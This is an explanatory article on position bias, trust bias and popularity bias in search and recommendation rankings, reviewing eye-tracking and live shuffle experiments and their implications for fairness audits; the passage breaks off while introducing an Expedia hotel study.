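# Position bias and popularity bias in ranked recommendation lists, and what trust in the top results means for fairness

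## Ranked lists, clicks and the two biases

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as films, products or job candidates, from a large collection and offers them to a particular user. Most recommenders present their selection as a ranked list. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which the system gives each item a score estimating how much the user would like it, then builds the list from the items with the highest scores. Search engines do much the same in response to a typed query, so *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) treats search and recommendation as one family of systems.

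People look at and click the top items in a ranked list more than the items' quality explains (position bias), and recommenders favour items that are already popular (popularity bias). Many services use clicks on one list to compute the next, so an item with an early lead can keep it regardless of its quality. Sellers, musicians, authors and job applicants depend on their position in these lists for part of their income.

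A ranking should be based on relevance, which is the probability that a given user would judge an item useful after inspecting it properly, wherever it appears in the list. Relevance depends on both the user and the item, since a programmer and a herpetologist who search for "python" want different pages. When many users share one ranking, an item's relevance is the proportion of those users who would find it useful. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) give a job applicant a relevance of 0.77 when 77% of the employers who issue the query would find that applicant relevant.

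A provider is the person or organisation behind a ranked item, such as the owner of a guesthouse on a booking site. The role can change with the product. On a job board, employers are the providers and applicants are the users, but in a recruiter's search tool, applicants are the providers.

### Why a click is weaker evidence than a rating

A system that ranks items by relevance needs evidence of which items are relevant. A company can pay people to judge items by hand, but Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, point out that this takes time and money and that the annotators' preferences may not match those of real users. Clicks are an appealing alternative for training rankings because they arrive in large numbers at almost no extra cost and come from the people the list is meant to serve.

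A click gives little information about a user's preferences. Someone who gives a film two stars out of five has reported a dislike, which a click cannot do. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) classes clicks, views and purchases as implicit feedback, which offers only a partial signal of liking and no direct signal of disliking. A missing click is even harder to interpret, because the user may have looked at the item and rejected it, or never looked at it. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the service cannot observe which happened. A program that treats every missing click as a rejection will therefore penalize items that users never saw.

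Ratings have faults too. People choose what to rate, so the ratings a service collects are not a fair sample of all opinions, and a user who dislikes an item may rate it less harshly after seeing many high ratings. Still, a rating records a judgement of the item, while a click often records only a decision to find out more, based on a title and a picture.

Collecting more clicks reduces noise but not bias. A stray click on a useless item is noise, and Vardasbi and colleagues note that noise averages out over many clicks. Bias pushes in the same direction every time, so a million biased clicks give an answer that is more precise than a thousand would give, but just as wrong.

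### Better, seen more, or believed more

If the restaurant at the top of a food-delivery app gets the most taps, it may be because it suits the app's users better than the others do. In that case, the taps reflect relevance without distortion.

An item may also get more clicks because more people have seen it. Examination is the event that a user looks at an item in the list. Someone ordering lunch on a phone who reads the first four names and stops has examined four restaurants. The examination probability of a rank, also called its propensity, is the chance that a user looks at an item placed there. Position bias is the effect of an item's place in the list on how often people examine and click it, apart from its relevance. If a noodle bar gets fewer orders on days when the app lists it sixth than on days when the app lists it first, with the same menu and prices, it is losing orders to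 position bias.

The third possibility is that people trust the ranking. Trust bias is the tendency to judge an item more relevant, after looking at it, because it is ranked high. For example, a diner reads the description of the top restaurant, finds nothing remarkable in it, and orders anyway, assuming it was ranked first for a reason.

Users are more likely to examine results at the top of a list (position bias) and more likely to trust them (trust bias), so a raw click count mixes both effects with relevance. Vardasbi and colleagues describe position bias as preventing clicks, because users do not click what they have not examined, and trust bias as adding clicks that users' own preferences would not have produced. Giving more weight to clicks at low ranks compensates for the missing clicks but does not correct for the surplus clicks at the top.

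A user in a hurry may do well to trust the top results if the service usually ranks items well, because a high position is then evidence in an item's favor. But a click based on that trust partly reflects the score that put the item on top, so it gives the service less new information than it appears to.

Researchers define position bias differently. Chen and colleagues include the effect of an item's position on both whether users see it and how they judge it. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) lists trust bias separately and adds selection bias, meaning that users can choose only from what the service showed them. Before comparing two measurements of "position bias", it helps to check whether each includes trust.

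### Two items, 500 clicks and 250 clicks

A small example shows how the error enters the data and why it stays. Suppose a shop shows two lamps 1,000 times each, with A in first place and B in second. The lamps are equally good, and each is relevant to half of all users. Every user looks at first place, but only half look at second. Ignoring trust for now, assume that users click on a lamp exactly when they have looked at it and found it relevant. The chance of a click is then the examination probability multiplied by the relevance.

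| | Relevance | Examination probability | Times shown | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp A | 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Lamp B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 250 |

A program that counts clicks will score A as twice as good as B. Dividing by the number of showings does not help, because both lamps were shown 1,000 times, so the click rates are 50% and 25%. The click log doesn't show that this score is wrong, since two lamps with relevance 0.5 and 0.25 would get the same 500 and 250 clicks if every user examined both. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) makes the general point that nobody can observe examination or relevance directly, and that many different values of the two can usually explain the same clicks equally well.

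When the shop updates its ranking, A stays first because it has more clicks. The next 1,000 showings again bring about 500 clicks for A and 250 for B, raising the totals to about 1,000 and 500. The ratio is still two to one, but the shop now has twice as much data supporting the false conclusion that A is better. If B had started first, the same procedure would have produced the same evidence in favour of B.

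B cannot overtake A by being more relevant either. In second place, it gets 500 clicks per 1,000 showings multiplied by its relevance, the share of users who would like it. If 90% of users would like B, it gets 450 clicks, fewer than A's 500. If every user would like it, B ties with A.

If the shop knew the examination probabilities, it could divide each item's clicks by the probability for its rank, which is the idea behind inverse propensity scoring. That gives 500 for A and 250/0.5 = 500 for B, which is correct. But the correction gives the wrong answer when users trust the top result. Suppose that one in ten of the users who see A and do not find it useful click it anyway because it is first. A then has 550 clicks, and after the division it leads B by 550 to 500.

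A ranking shapes clicks, and those clicks shape the next ranking, forming a feedback loop. Chen and colleagues describe three repeating steps in which users generate data, the data train a model, and the model selects what users see next. Morik and colleagues illustrate the loop with an imaginary news page that starts the day with 20 articles in random order, each with a counter at zero. The first reader opens the third article, which raises its counter to one and moves it to the top for the second reader, where it is more likely to be clicked again. Even with unlimited readers, the counters may not come to reflect the proportion of people who want each article.

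### Popularity in the data and popularity that the algorithm adds

Lamp A is now more popular than lamp B, with 1,000 clicks to 500, so the second bias, popularity bias, becomes relevant. A system has this bias if it recommends already popular items too often relative to some baseline. For example, a listener who plays mostly obscure folk records opens a streaming app and finds this month's chart hits.

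Some products are more popular because they are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised, and some songs appeal to more people, so uneven popularity alone doesn't show that a recommender is at fault. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) calls this pre-existing skew the natural bias in the data and separates it from what a recommender does to reinforce it. Its example of reinforcement is the "frequently bought together" box in an online shop. A rule that picks the most common combinations of purchases will tend to pick ones that contain bestsellers, even if no one programmed it to prefer them, because niche products seldom appear in enough baskets.

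How much popularity bias an algorithm adds depends on the baseline used for comparison. Chen and colleagues say that popularity bias exists when a system recommends popular items "even more frequently than their popularity would warrant". By this definition, a song with 10% of all plays that fills 10% of the recommendation slots shows no bias, and one that fills 25% does. Other authors object to any strong emphasis on popular items. Klimashevskaia and colleagues would reserve the term for cases where the emphasis limits the value of the system or harms somebody. Their definition keeps attention on consequences, but researchers would have to settle who has been harmed before they could report the size of the bias. With a stated baseline, they can measure the bias before making that judgement.

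A recommender can meet the proportional baseline and still widen the gap in clicks between two equally good lamps. Suppose the shop keeps A in first place and B in second, and also begins to divide showings in proportion to the clicks from the round before. After the first round, A gets 2,000 showings for every 1,000 of B's. A collects 1,000 clicks and B collects 250, a ratio of four to one. If the shop divides the next round of showings four to one, the ratio of clicks becomes eight to one. The ratio doubles every round, even though the recommender gives each lamp exactly the share of showings that its recorded popularity appears to justify.

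The loop preserves an early error when the number of showings is fixed, and enlarges it when clicks also lead to further showings. It also makes natural popularity harder to distinguish from added popularity, since today's play counts already include the effects of last year's recommendations. *InfoRank* (2024), which presents a method for learning rankings from clicks, shows position bias and popularity bias as parts of a single loop. An analyst who corrects for only one of them may find that the other still affects the same numbers.

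### Who can lose, and what an audit has to ask

A ranking gives providers exposure, which is the attention an item can expect given the ranks at which the service shows it. Using the examination probabilities from the lamp example, a guesthouse that a booking site places first in half of its searches and second in the other half has an exposure of 0.75 per search. Singh and Joachims call exposure the scarce resource that rankings allocate. It is scarce because only one guesthouse can be first in each search.

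Providers can lose sales, listeners or interviews, and newcomers are in the worst position because their competitors already have clicks. Users lose when a list hides things they would have liked, and those with unusual tastes lose most. The service may also waste its best slots on products that customers would have bought anyway, and people who find the recommendations obvious may stop using them. A service that equates popularity with quality is also easy to manipulate with fake accounts and automated clicks. Ekstrand and colleagues note that recommendations also affect people who are neither users nor providers, such as couriers, whose work depends on which restaurants a delivery app recommends.

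Not every popular recommendation is harmful. When a service has no information about a new user, bestsellers are a sensible first offer, and a few familiar titles can reassure someone that the rest of the list is worth a look. Ekstrand and colleagues use "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for a moral or legal judgement on it. The distinction is useful because some biases are unfair, some have no bearing on fairness, and some are introduced deliberately by designers to offset an existing bias.

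Even perfect knowledge of relevance would not settle whether a ranking is fair. Morik and colleagues imagine a news page where 51% of readers want only the ten right-leaning articles and 49% want only the ten left-leaning ones. Sorting by true relevance puts all ten right-leaning articles above all ten left-leaning ones, so a difference of two percentage points in readers' preferences produces a large difference in exposure.

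An audit therefore has to keep measurement apart from judgement, and it has to take the measurements in the right order. Consider an auditor who skips the click correction and applies the rule that exposure should be proportional to merit, where merit usually means estimated relevance. Lamp A has twice the exposure of lamp B and twice the clicks. The ranking passes the test perfectly, although the lamps are equally good and B gets half the attention. To avoid that result, an auditor would need to answer these questions in sequence:

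1. Do users of this particular list look at the top ranks more, and do they also believe them more?
2. What is the examination probability of each rank, and under which assumptions about how people click?
3. How relevant is each item once the effects of position and trust are out of the click counts?
4. Does the system over-recommend popular items, against which baseline, and how much of their popularity came from earlier placement?
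5. Which providers or groups receive how much exposure, over what period, and by what standard is that division fair?
6. If the service changes the ranking, who gains and who pays for it?

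## Testing in the laboratory whether users look at the top results and trust them

Researchers can't tell from a click log whether people missed an unclicked item or saw it and rejected it. In a laboratory, they can record where people look as well as what they click, and rearrange the list to see what changes.

### How eye tracking works

A typical eye tracker shines a light on the participant's eyes and films the reflections. Software then uses the angle between the reflections from the pupil and the cornea to calculate where on the screen the participant is looking. Each session starts with a calibration, in which the participant looks at a few known points.

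Eyes move in jumps. They rest on a spot for about 200 to 300 milliseconds, which is called a fixation, and then take 40 to 50 milliseconds to jump to the next spot. People take in very little during the jump, so researchers count fixations. They draw a box around each item on the page and treat the item as examined if at least one fixation lands in its box.

This measure of examination has errors. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, checked which results their participants had looked at before clicking. The eye tracker recorded a look at the result before only 90.6% of clicks on the first result and 81.8% of clicks on the sixth. People rarely click on a link they haven't seen, so the tracker probably missed some looks. Researchers also disagree about how long a fixation must last, with some counting anything over 50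 milliseconds and others starting at 100, so a quick glance can count as examination in one experiment but not in another.

### Two explanations for the first result's clicks

Joachims and colleagues ran their experiment at Cornell University in two phases. In the first, 34 undergraduates answered ten questions using Google, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. Five questions were navigational, meaning the student had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician. The other five were informational, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. Students typed their own queries and could click on anything.

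Users looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but they clicked first on the first result far more often than on the second. Attention fell faster after rank 2, and fell sharply again after about rank 6, because only five or six results fitted on the screen without scrolling. Below that point, rank made less difference.

The students may have clicked the first result more often than the second because it was better, or because Google had put it first. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which, since a search engine that works properly ranks better results higher. The researchers had to change the order of the results to separate the effect of position from that of quality.

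### Swapping and reversing Google's results

For the second phase, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 students and got usable eye-tracking data from 16. Six of these saw Google's own order (the normal condition), five saw the top two results switched (the swapped condition), and five saw the whole page of about ten results in reverse order (the reversed condition). A program between the students' computers and Google rearranged the results and removed the advertisements. When the researchers asked afterwards, no student had suspected anything.

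The researchers also needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on position. Five judges who had not taken part in the searches saw the results in random order and ranked them by how promising their snippets looked. A snippet is the title, short extract and address that a search engine displays for each result. The table below gives the number of results pages on which students clicked the top two results. "First" and "second" refer to the order on the student's screen.

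| Condition | Judges' view | Clicked only first | Clicked only second | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First better | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | Equal | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Normal | Second better | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Swapped | First better | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Swapped | Equal | 11 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| Swapped | Second better | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |

In the normal condition, the more relevant result received 19 of 20 single clicks when it was first but only 2 of 7 when it was second. If students had chosen by relevance alone, its share of clicks would have been the same in both positions.

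The normal condition leaves some doubt, though, because Google's ranking may have been right when the judges preferred the second result. The swapped condition avoids this problem because the result in second place is the one Google had ranked first. Students still clicked the better result in only 7 of 17 cases when it was second, compared with 15 of 16 when it was first.

When the judges saw no difference between the two results, 20 of 24 single clicks across both conditions went to the first result. In the swapped condition alone, the first result got 11 of 14, even though Google had ranked the other one higher.

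Relevance also affected which result the students clicked. Across both conditions, the second result got 2 of 36 single clicks when the first was better, 4 of 24 when they were equal and 9 of 24 when the second was better. So even when the second result was better, the students clicked the first more often.

### Trust, or stopping early

The 2005 paper concluded that users have "substantial trust" in the search engine. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, reported the same click counts but concluded only that position influences clicks. They conjectured that trust was the reason.

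The caution is justified because the click table includes pages where the student may never have compared the two results. In the first phase, students had looked at the second result before only 56.8% of their clicks on the first. Even allowing for looks that the tracker missed, many students clicked the first result without considering the second. Some may have trusted Google, while others may have stopped reading once they saw a result that looked good enough.

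Giving more weight to clicks at low ranks can correct click data for users who stop looking before they reach the end of the list, but not for users' trust in the top results.

Another weakness is that the 199 results pages came from about eleven students. The 2007 article reports a p-value of 0.003 for the difference in both conditions, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if position had no effect. But that calculation treats each page as independent evidence. A student who habitually clicks the first link contributes many similar pages, so the result is less certain than the p-value implies.

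### What students did when the whole page was upside down

The reversed condition tests how far down the page people will look for a good result when the top results are poor. Students looked at more results than in the normal condition, and the average rank of their clicks moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had clicked the same documents as students in the normal condition, the average rank would have been about 8.3 on a page of ten. So students noticed that the top results were bad, but their average click moved only about a quarter of the way to that rank. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

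The results users clicked were worse by the judges' ranking. Joachims and colleagues call this quality-of-context bias, meaning that people accept a weaker result when the results around it are also weak. A click therefore partly reflects how a result compares with the others on the page.

That suggests a more cautious way to read clicks. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, we can reasonably infer that they preferred the third to the second, since people usually look at the results just above the one they click. Such inferences matched the judges' assessments 80.8% of the time in the first phase, which is good given that the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. In the reversed condition, the match rate was similar, at 83.0%.

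A similar rule, that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it, was 84.1% accurate in the first phase. But much of that accuracy comes from Google's ordering. According to Joachims and colleagues, the rule would have been 62.4% accurate even if users had blindly clicked the first link every time. A reversed list is a better test of a method for interpreting clicks, because agreement with the existing ranking no longer helps.

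### The German replication

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported an experiment with the same three conditions. Students strongly tended to choose higher results even when the snippets there were less relevant. When the ranking was worse, they examined it more carefully but still succeeded less often. Several of the Cornell researchers wrote both papers, and the designs match closely, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations.

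Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski independently repeated the experiment in Germany, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (2018). Their participants were 25 students, most of them studying library and information management or a related subject. Each student did ten search tasks in one of the three conditions. The researchers wrote new tasks about local topics, such as finding the homepage of a Hamburg zoo, and supplied fixed results pages, so students could not type their own queries.

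The students spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a results page in the normal condition, 23.4 in the swapped condition and 37.6 in the reversed one. The result Google ranked best got about 80% of first clicks when it was at rank 1, about 55% at rank 2 and about 50% at rank 10.

The drop from 80% to 55% fits the Cornell finding, because students in the swapped condition looked at the top two results almost equally. More surprisingly, moving the best result from second to last place lowered the figure by only another five points. This may be partly because of the results listed above it. In the swapped list, the best result sat just below Google's second choice, which was often a plausible answer. In the reversed list, a student reading from the top saw Google's weakest results first and had reason to keep going. With about eight people in each condition, though, a five-point difference could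 easily be chance.

The German researchers then tested which factor better explained what students looked at and clicked. They used F values, which compare the variation associated with a factor with the variation left unexplained.

| | Position | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on looking (F value) | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Effect on clicking (F value) | 8.3 | 33.7 |

Position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had a much stronger influence than position on what they clicked. Schultheiß and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis that students would prefer high-ranked results even when these were irrelevant. This conflicts with what Pan and colleagues concluded.

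### How much the two experiments disagree

Position affected clicks in both experiments. In the German data, its effect was statistically significant even after controlling for relevance, and the same result lost a large share of its clicks when it moved down one place. Their findings differ on whether position or relevance matters more, which depends partly on the results the researchers showed people.

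The measured effect of relevance depends on how much the results in a list differ in relevance. If a list contains one official homepage and nine obviously wrong pages, most people will find the homepage, and relevance will appear to have a strong effect. If the list contains ten decent answers of similar quality, position will appear to decide almost everything. Half of the German tasks asked for a particular page, and the informational tasks had definite answers, such as the year in which a clinic opened. We can therefore infer little from a high F value for relevance in that setting about how people choose among 30 similar hotels.

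The experiments also measured relevance differently. Schultheiß and colleagues asked the participants themselves to rate each snippet from 0 to 100 after every task, and considered this an improvement on outside judges. Outside judges sometimes misread what a searcher wanted, which weakens the link between relevance and clicks. But the students gave their ratings after they had clicked. Someone who has just found the answer on a page knows that its snippet was useful, and people may also rate their own choices generously. Either would strengthen the link.

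The title of the German paper suggests that trust in Google has declined. The experiment can't establish that, because the country, the tasks, the judges and the freedom to type queries changed as well as the date. Schultheiß and colleagues acknowledge that the students may also have been unusually good at searching, since their courses covered it.

### Good answers placed low on the page

In *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) used a design that makes trust easier to separate from inattention. Each task had one clearly best result, the target, which they placed at rank 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8. Eighteen people aged 18 to 50 provided usable data. Each did twelve tasks, and the researchers rotated the target's rank so that every task appeared with the target at each of the six ranks.

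The next table gives the percentage of people who looked at the target and the percentage who clicked it. Each figure is based on 18 people, so one person accounts for almost six percentage points.

| Rank of target | Navigational: looked | Navigational: clicked | Informational: looked | Informational: clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 83% | 94% | 33% |
| 4 | 72% | 39% | 89% | 17% |
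| 5 | 56% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 56% | 33% | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

Much of the loss at low ranks is due to people not looking. At rank 8 in the informational tasks, only four of the 18 saw the target. But that can't explain the figures for rank 2, where almost everyone looked at the target. In informational tasks, only a third clicked it there, compared with 89% when it was first.

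When people found the target, they looked at it for about as long in informational tasks as in navigational ones, and often lingered on it without clicking. Guan and Cutrell suggest that people followed the search engine's order rather than their own sense of what was relevant. In a questionnaire, participants agreed strongly that they expected to find what they wanted in the top five results, with an average of 5.78 on a seven-point scale.

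This is the best evidence for trust bias among these experiments because it compares what people examined with what they chose. It also suggests that trust depends on the task. Someone looking for a company's homepage can recognize it from the name and address, so the ranking adds little. Someone looking for a fact often can't tell from a snippet whether the page contains it, so the ranking is one of the few clues they have.

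Habit could still explain some of the clicks on the first result. Opening a page takes a few seconds, and a person who can't tell which of several pages has the answer may try them in order without believing that the first is better. When the target was at rank 4 or lower, people clicked the first result 46% of the time on average. An experimenter could test for this habit by telling half the participants that the order was random. If they favoured the first result as much as the other half did, trust would not be the reason.

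### An item that stands out

The experiments so far used plain lists in which every result looked much the same, but shopping pages have photographs, prices, star ratings and coloured badges that compete for attention. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking*, Sarvi, Heuss and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a list contains an outlier, their term for an item that looks unlike its neighbours.

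Forty university students and staff took part in the experiment while webcams tracked their eyes. One pair of pages imitated Amazon's results for "smart phone", and in one version the third phone had a higher price, a longer description and coloured sales tags. Another pair imitated a site for finding research papers, where the fourth paper had an unusual thumbnail and a very large number of stars from programmers.

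Without an outlier, people read downwards from the top and gave the first items the most attention. On the shopping page with the outlier, people on average looked at the third phone first and gave it the most attention, while the items above it got less than they did without the outlier. The unusual paper also drew the most fixations and viewing time, but it changed the order in which people read the list much less.

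An auditor who assigns each rank a fixed amount of attention would miss this. The seller in first place loses attention when a competitor two places below gets a bright badge, even though neither has moved. The experiment doesn't show which feature was responsible, since the phone differed in several ways, and a single page for each condition provides little evidence of how large the effect usually is.

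Outliers may also attract attention they don't deserve. In a collection of academic search results, Sarvi and colleagues looked for papers with unusual citation counts among the top 20. Depending on the statistical method, 88.5% to 90.1% of these papers were irrelevant according to the click data, compared with 83.3% of all papers in the top 20. Clicks are a flawed measure of relevance, so the difference is only suggestive.

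### Rows of films

Streaming services such as Netflix present most of their recommendations in carousels, which are rows of items that slide sideways. The rows are stacked vertically, and each usually has a title such as "Comedy". A film in a carousel therefore has two positions, its row and its place in the row.

The evidence on how people look at carousels comes largely from one dataset, RecGaze, which contains eye-tracking records of 87 people in Bratislava and Amsterdam. Each person saw 30 desktop screens and picked a film to watch from each one. Each screen had ten rows of 15 films, one row per genre. A row showed five films at a time, and the user clicked an arrow to see the next five. The designers put the genres in random order but sorted the films within each row by popularity.

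de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Riding the Carousel*, found that people usually started near the top left and worked downwards, with a lot of movement back and forth between the top two rows. They seldom skipped a row. After sliding a row sideways, however, they tended to read the new films from right to left. The arrow was on the right, and so were their eyes, so the first new film they looked at was often the one that had just appeared at the right-hand edge. A service that puts its best remaining film at the left of the second set is putting it where people look last. The researchers suggest reversing the order after each slide, but have not yet tested the change on a working service.

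Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, used 2,375 screens from the same dataset to check assumptions that researchers had borrowed from web search. People looked at the first film in the top row on 90.8% of screens but at that row's title on only 25.8%, which is evidence against the assumption that people read a row's title to decide whether to look at its films. Some may have read titles out of the corner of their eye, which a tracker wouldn't record.

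They also tested whether people who have examined a film are equally likely to click it wherever it appears. Since the genres were in random order, films in the first row should have been about as attractive as films in the sixth. But when people examined the second film in a row, they clicked it 3.9% of the time in the first row and 1.3% of the time in the sixth. For the third film, the figures were 3.3% and 1.5%. The differences for the other three visible films were not statistically significant.

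Kang and colleagues say that this looks very similar to trust bias. It may be trust bias, but two features of the experiment could produce the same pattern without any trust. Every screen ended with exactly one choice, and people who reached the sixth row had usually examined many films by then, so each film had a smaller chance of being picked. People who stopped at the first row had examined only a few, which raises that row's click rate.

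Second, everyone saw the same 30 screens. The comparison draws on thousands of examinations, but on at most 30 films in second place in the first row and another 30 in the sixth. A few especially appealing films could account for part of the gap. A new experiment could address this by showing different people the same films in different rows.

RecGaze can't separate the effects of position and popularity within a row either, because the most popular film was always on the left. Randomizing the order of films as well as rows would have let researchers tell them apart.

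### Designing a new test

Researchers planning a laboratory test first have to decide what they need the sample to show, because a small one can reveal that position matters but can't measure the effect precisely. If 2 of 7 clicks are successes, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

The Cornell experiment also shows how little usable data such a study can produce. In the swapped condition, 114 results pages yielded only 17 single clicks where the second result was better. To estimate a rate near 40% to within ten percentage points, a researcher would need about 92 such clicks, or roughly 620 pages at the same yield. That would require about 27 students in that condition alone, and more if each student's clicks tend to be alike.

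Guan and Cutrell chose the queries and placed the target themselves, which made every task informative and let them learn more from each participant, but also made the searches less realistic. People who type their own queries know what they meant and, as in many real searches, can try different words when the results are poor. Participants shown fixed pages can't do that. The German students also had at most three minutes per task and an experimenter in the room, either of which could have changed how carefully they read.

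The tasks should resemble the decisions that the ranking affects. Students looking up a fact lose little by clicking a bad link, while a recruiter who overlooks a good applicant may regret it for years. It isn't safe to assume that the recruiter will trust the top results to the same extent as the students did. An audit of a hiring tool therefore needs participants who hire people as part of their work, and it should give them vacancies they understand.

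A sensible compromise for measuring relevance is to recruit judges from the same population as the users and show them the items in random order, without the ranking and before they have chosen anything. At least two people should judge some of the same items. In the second phase, the Cornell judges agreed on 82.5% of the pairs where both had a preference, so even careful people will sometimes call the wrong result better. It also helps to have them judge the snippet as well as the full page, because a click can only reflect what the user knew before opening the page.

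Finally, the test page should look like the real one, because small changes in layout can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Cutrell and Guan (2007), in *What are you looking for?*, found that longer snippets helped people with informational tasks but made them worse at navigational ones. The Cornell and German researchers removed advertisements to keep their pages uniform, which made the comparison cleaner but left out something real users see. An audit of a shopping site should keep the badges, prices and advertisements, and be run on phones if most customers use them, since the number of items that fit on the screen affects how far down people look.

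## Measuring the effect of position on working services

A working service has enough users to measure small effects, such as the difference in clicks between ranks 4 and 5, that a laboratory test with a few dozen people cannot detect. However, it usually records clicks and purchases rather than eye movements, so a live test measures the total effect of rank on clicking and cannot separate the effect of inattention from that of trust.

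### Shuffles, swaps and natural variation

The simplest live test is to shuffle the whole list for a random share of page views. Every item then has the same chance of appearing at every rank, so over many page views the items at rank 1 are no better than the items at rank 6, and any difference in their click rates comes from rank.

Shuffling a list tests all ranks at once, but some users will find the best item at the bottom. The harm depends on what the service shuffles. Reordering six related articles does little harm if all six are reasonable suggestions, but shuffling every flat in a city would fill the first page with flats the user can't afford. A shuffle can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. The Cornell students looked further down the page when the top results were poor, so a shuffled list may make attention look more even across the ranks than it normally is.

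A less disruptive test swaps two neighbouring items. For example, half of the users see the items at ranks 3 and 4 in the usual order, and the other half see them swapped. Each item appears at both ranks, so the analyst can compare its clicks at rank 3 with its clicks at rank 4. Few users lose much, since neighbouring items tend to have similar scores and the rest of the list stays the same. But the test identifies only the effect of moving between those two ranks. Comparing rank 1 with rank 10 takes nine such tests, one for each adjacent pair, and their errors accumulate. Turning the results into examination probabilities also requires a click model.

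Some tests move an item more than one place. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) describes work by Athey and Imbens on an experiment that demoted the best-matched search result to third place. This worsens the results users see more than swapping adjacent items does, but the effect should be larger and so easier to detect.

Analysts who can't run an experiment can look for changes in rank that have already happened. This doesn't harm users, but the reason for the change may also have affected clicks. If a delivery app moves soup up the list on cold days, soup will get more orders partly because of its rank and partly because of the weather. One solution is to compare advertisers with almost the same score, where the one slightly ahead got the better slot. This identifies the effect of the slot, at least for advertisers close to the cut-off. Ursu cites a study of search advertising by Narayanan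 and Kalyanam that uses this method.

### Ten million article recommendations

Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, ran a full shuffle for five months in 2017 on two services: Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a program for organizing references. Both displayed related articles in vertical lists of six. The researchers delivered about ten million recommendations, shuffled roughly half of them within their lists, and recorded 12,543 clicks.

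| | Sowiport | JabRef |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate at rank 1, algorithm's order | 0.243% | 1.281% |
| Click rate at rank 1, shuffled | 0.189% | 1.276% |
| Average click rate over all six ranks, shuffled | 0.123% | 0.683% |

In the shuffled lists, the click rate at the first rank was 53% above average on Sowiport and 87% above average on JabRef. If rank had no effect, every rank would have had about the average click rate. Click rates fell from one rank to the next about as steeply in the shuffled lists as in the unshuffled ones. On JabRef, an arbitrary article from the list had almost exactly the same click rate in first place as the article the algorithm had ranked highest.

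Users still took some account of what was recommended. About 1% of the recommendations were articles drawn at random from the entire collection, and on Sowiport these had a click rate of only 0.012%, less than a tenth of the rate for the algorithm's own choices. Collins and colleagues also tracked the article that the algorithm had ranked first before each shuffle, and found that it raised the click rate at whatever position it landed in, by 29% on average. So on Sowiport, being shown first raised an article's click rate more than being the algorithm's top choice did. This may reflect the algorithm as much as the users, because if all six articles were about equally good, readers had little reason to look past the first.

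The researchers also examined lists that the shuffle happened to put in roughly reverse order. In these lists, the first rank got fewer clicks than usual and the last got more. But these results are much less reliable than those for the full shuffle, because the lists contained only about 40,000 recommendations, which would produce around 50 clicks across six ranks at Sowiport's average click rate.

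Collins and colleagues cite two small user studies that found little or no effect of position in recommendation lists. In one, the researchers encouraged participants to examine the lists closely, which people browsing a library catalogue have no particular reason to do.

### How many displays a test needs

Click rates this low require very large samples. A common rule of thumb gives the number of displays needed at each of two ranks as

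n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the click rate and d is the difference the test should detect. The factor of 16 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, at the usual 5% significance level.

Collins and colleagues' overall click rate was about 0.125%. A relative difference of 20% is then 0.025 percentage points, so p is 0.00125 and d is 0.00025:

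16 × 0.00125 × 0.99875 / 0.00025² ≈ 320,000

The test therefore needs about 320,000 displays per rank, which would produce around 400 clicks at one rank and 480 at the other. Each shuffled list fills every rank, so 320,000 lists are enough to cover all the ranks. A site that shuffles 10,000 lists a day would need about a month.

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample, so detecting a 10% difference takes about 1.3 million displays per rank. This matters most for swaps, because neighbouring ranks often differ by less than 20%. A higher click rate greatly reduces the required sample, and at 4%, detecting a 20% difference takes only 9,600 displays per rank.

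The formula assumes that displays are independent, so a service with many returning users needs more data than the formula gives. The service can account for repeated displays to the same user by assigning users, rather than page views, to the shuffled or normal list and calculating the uncertainty from differences between users.

### Hotels in random order

Readers may click on the first plausible article because clicking takes almost no effort, but booking a hotel involves more money and more thought. Ursu analysed 166,036 hotel searches made on the travel site Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013, which displayed about 4.5 million hotel listings. In roughly a third of the searches, Expedia listed the hotels in random order.

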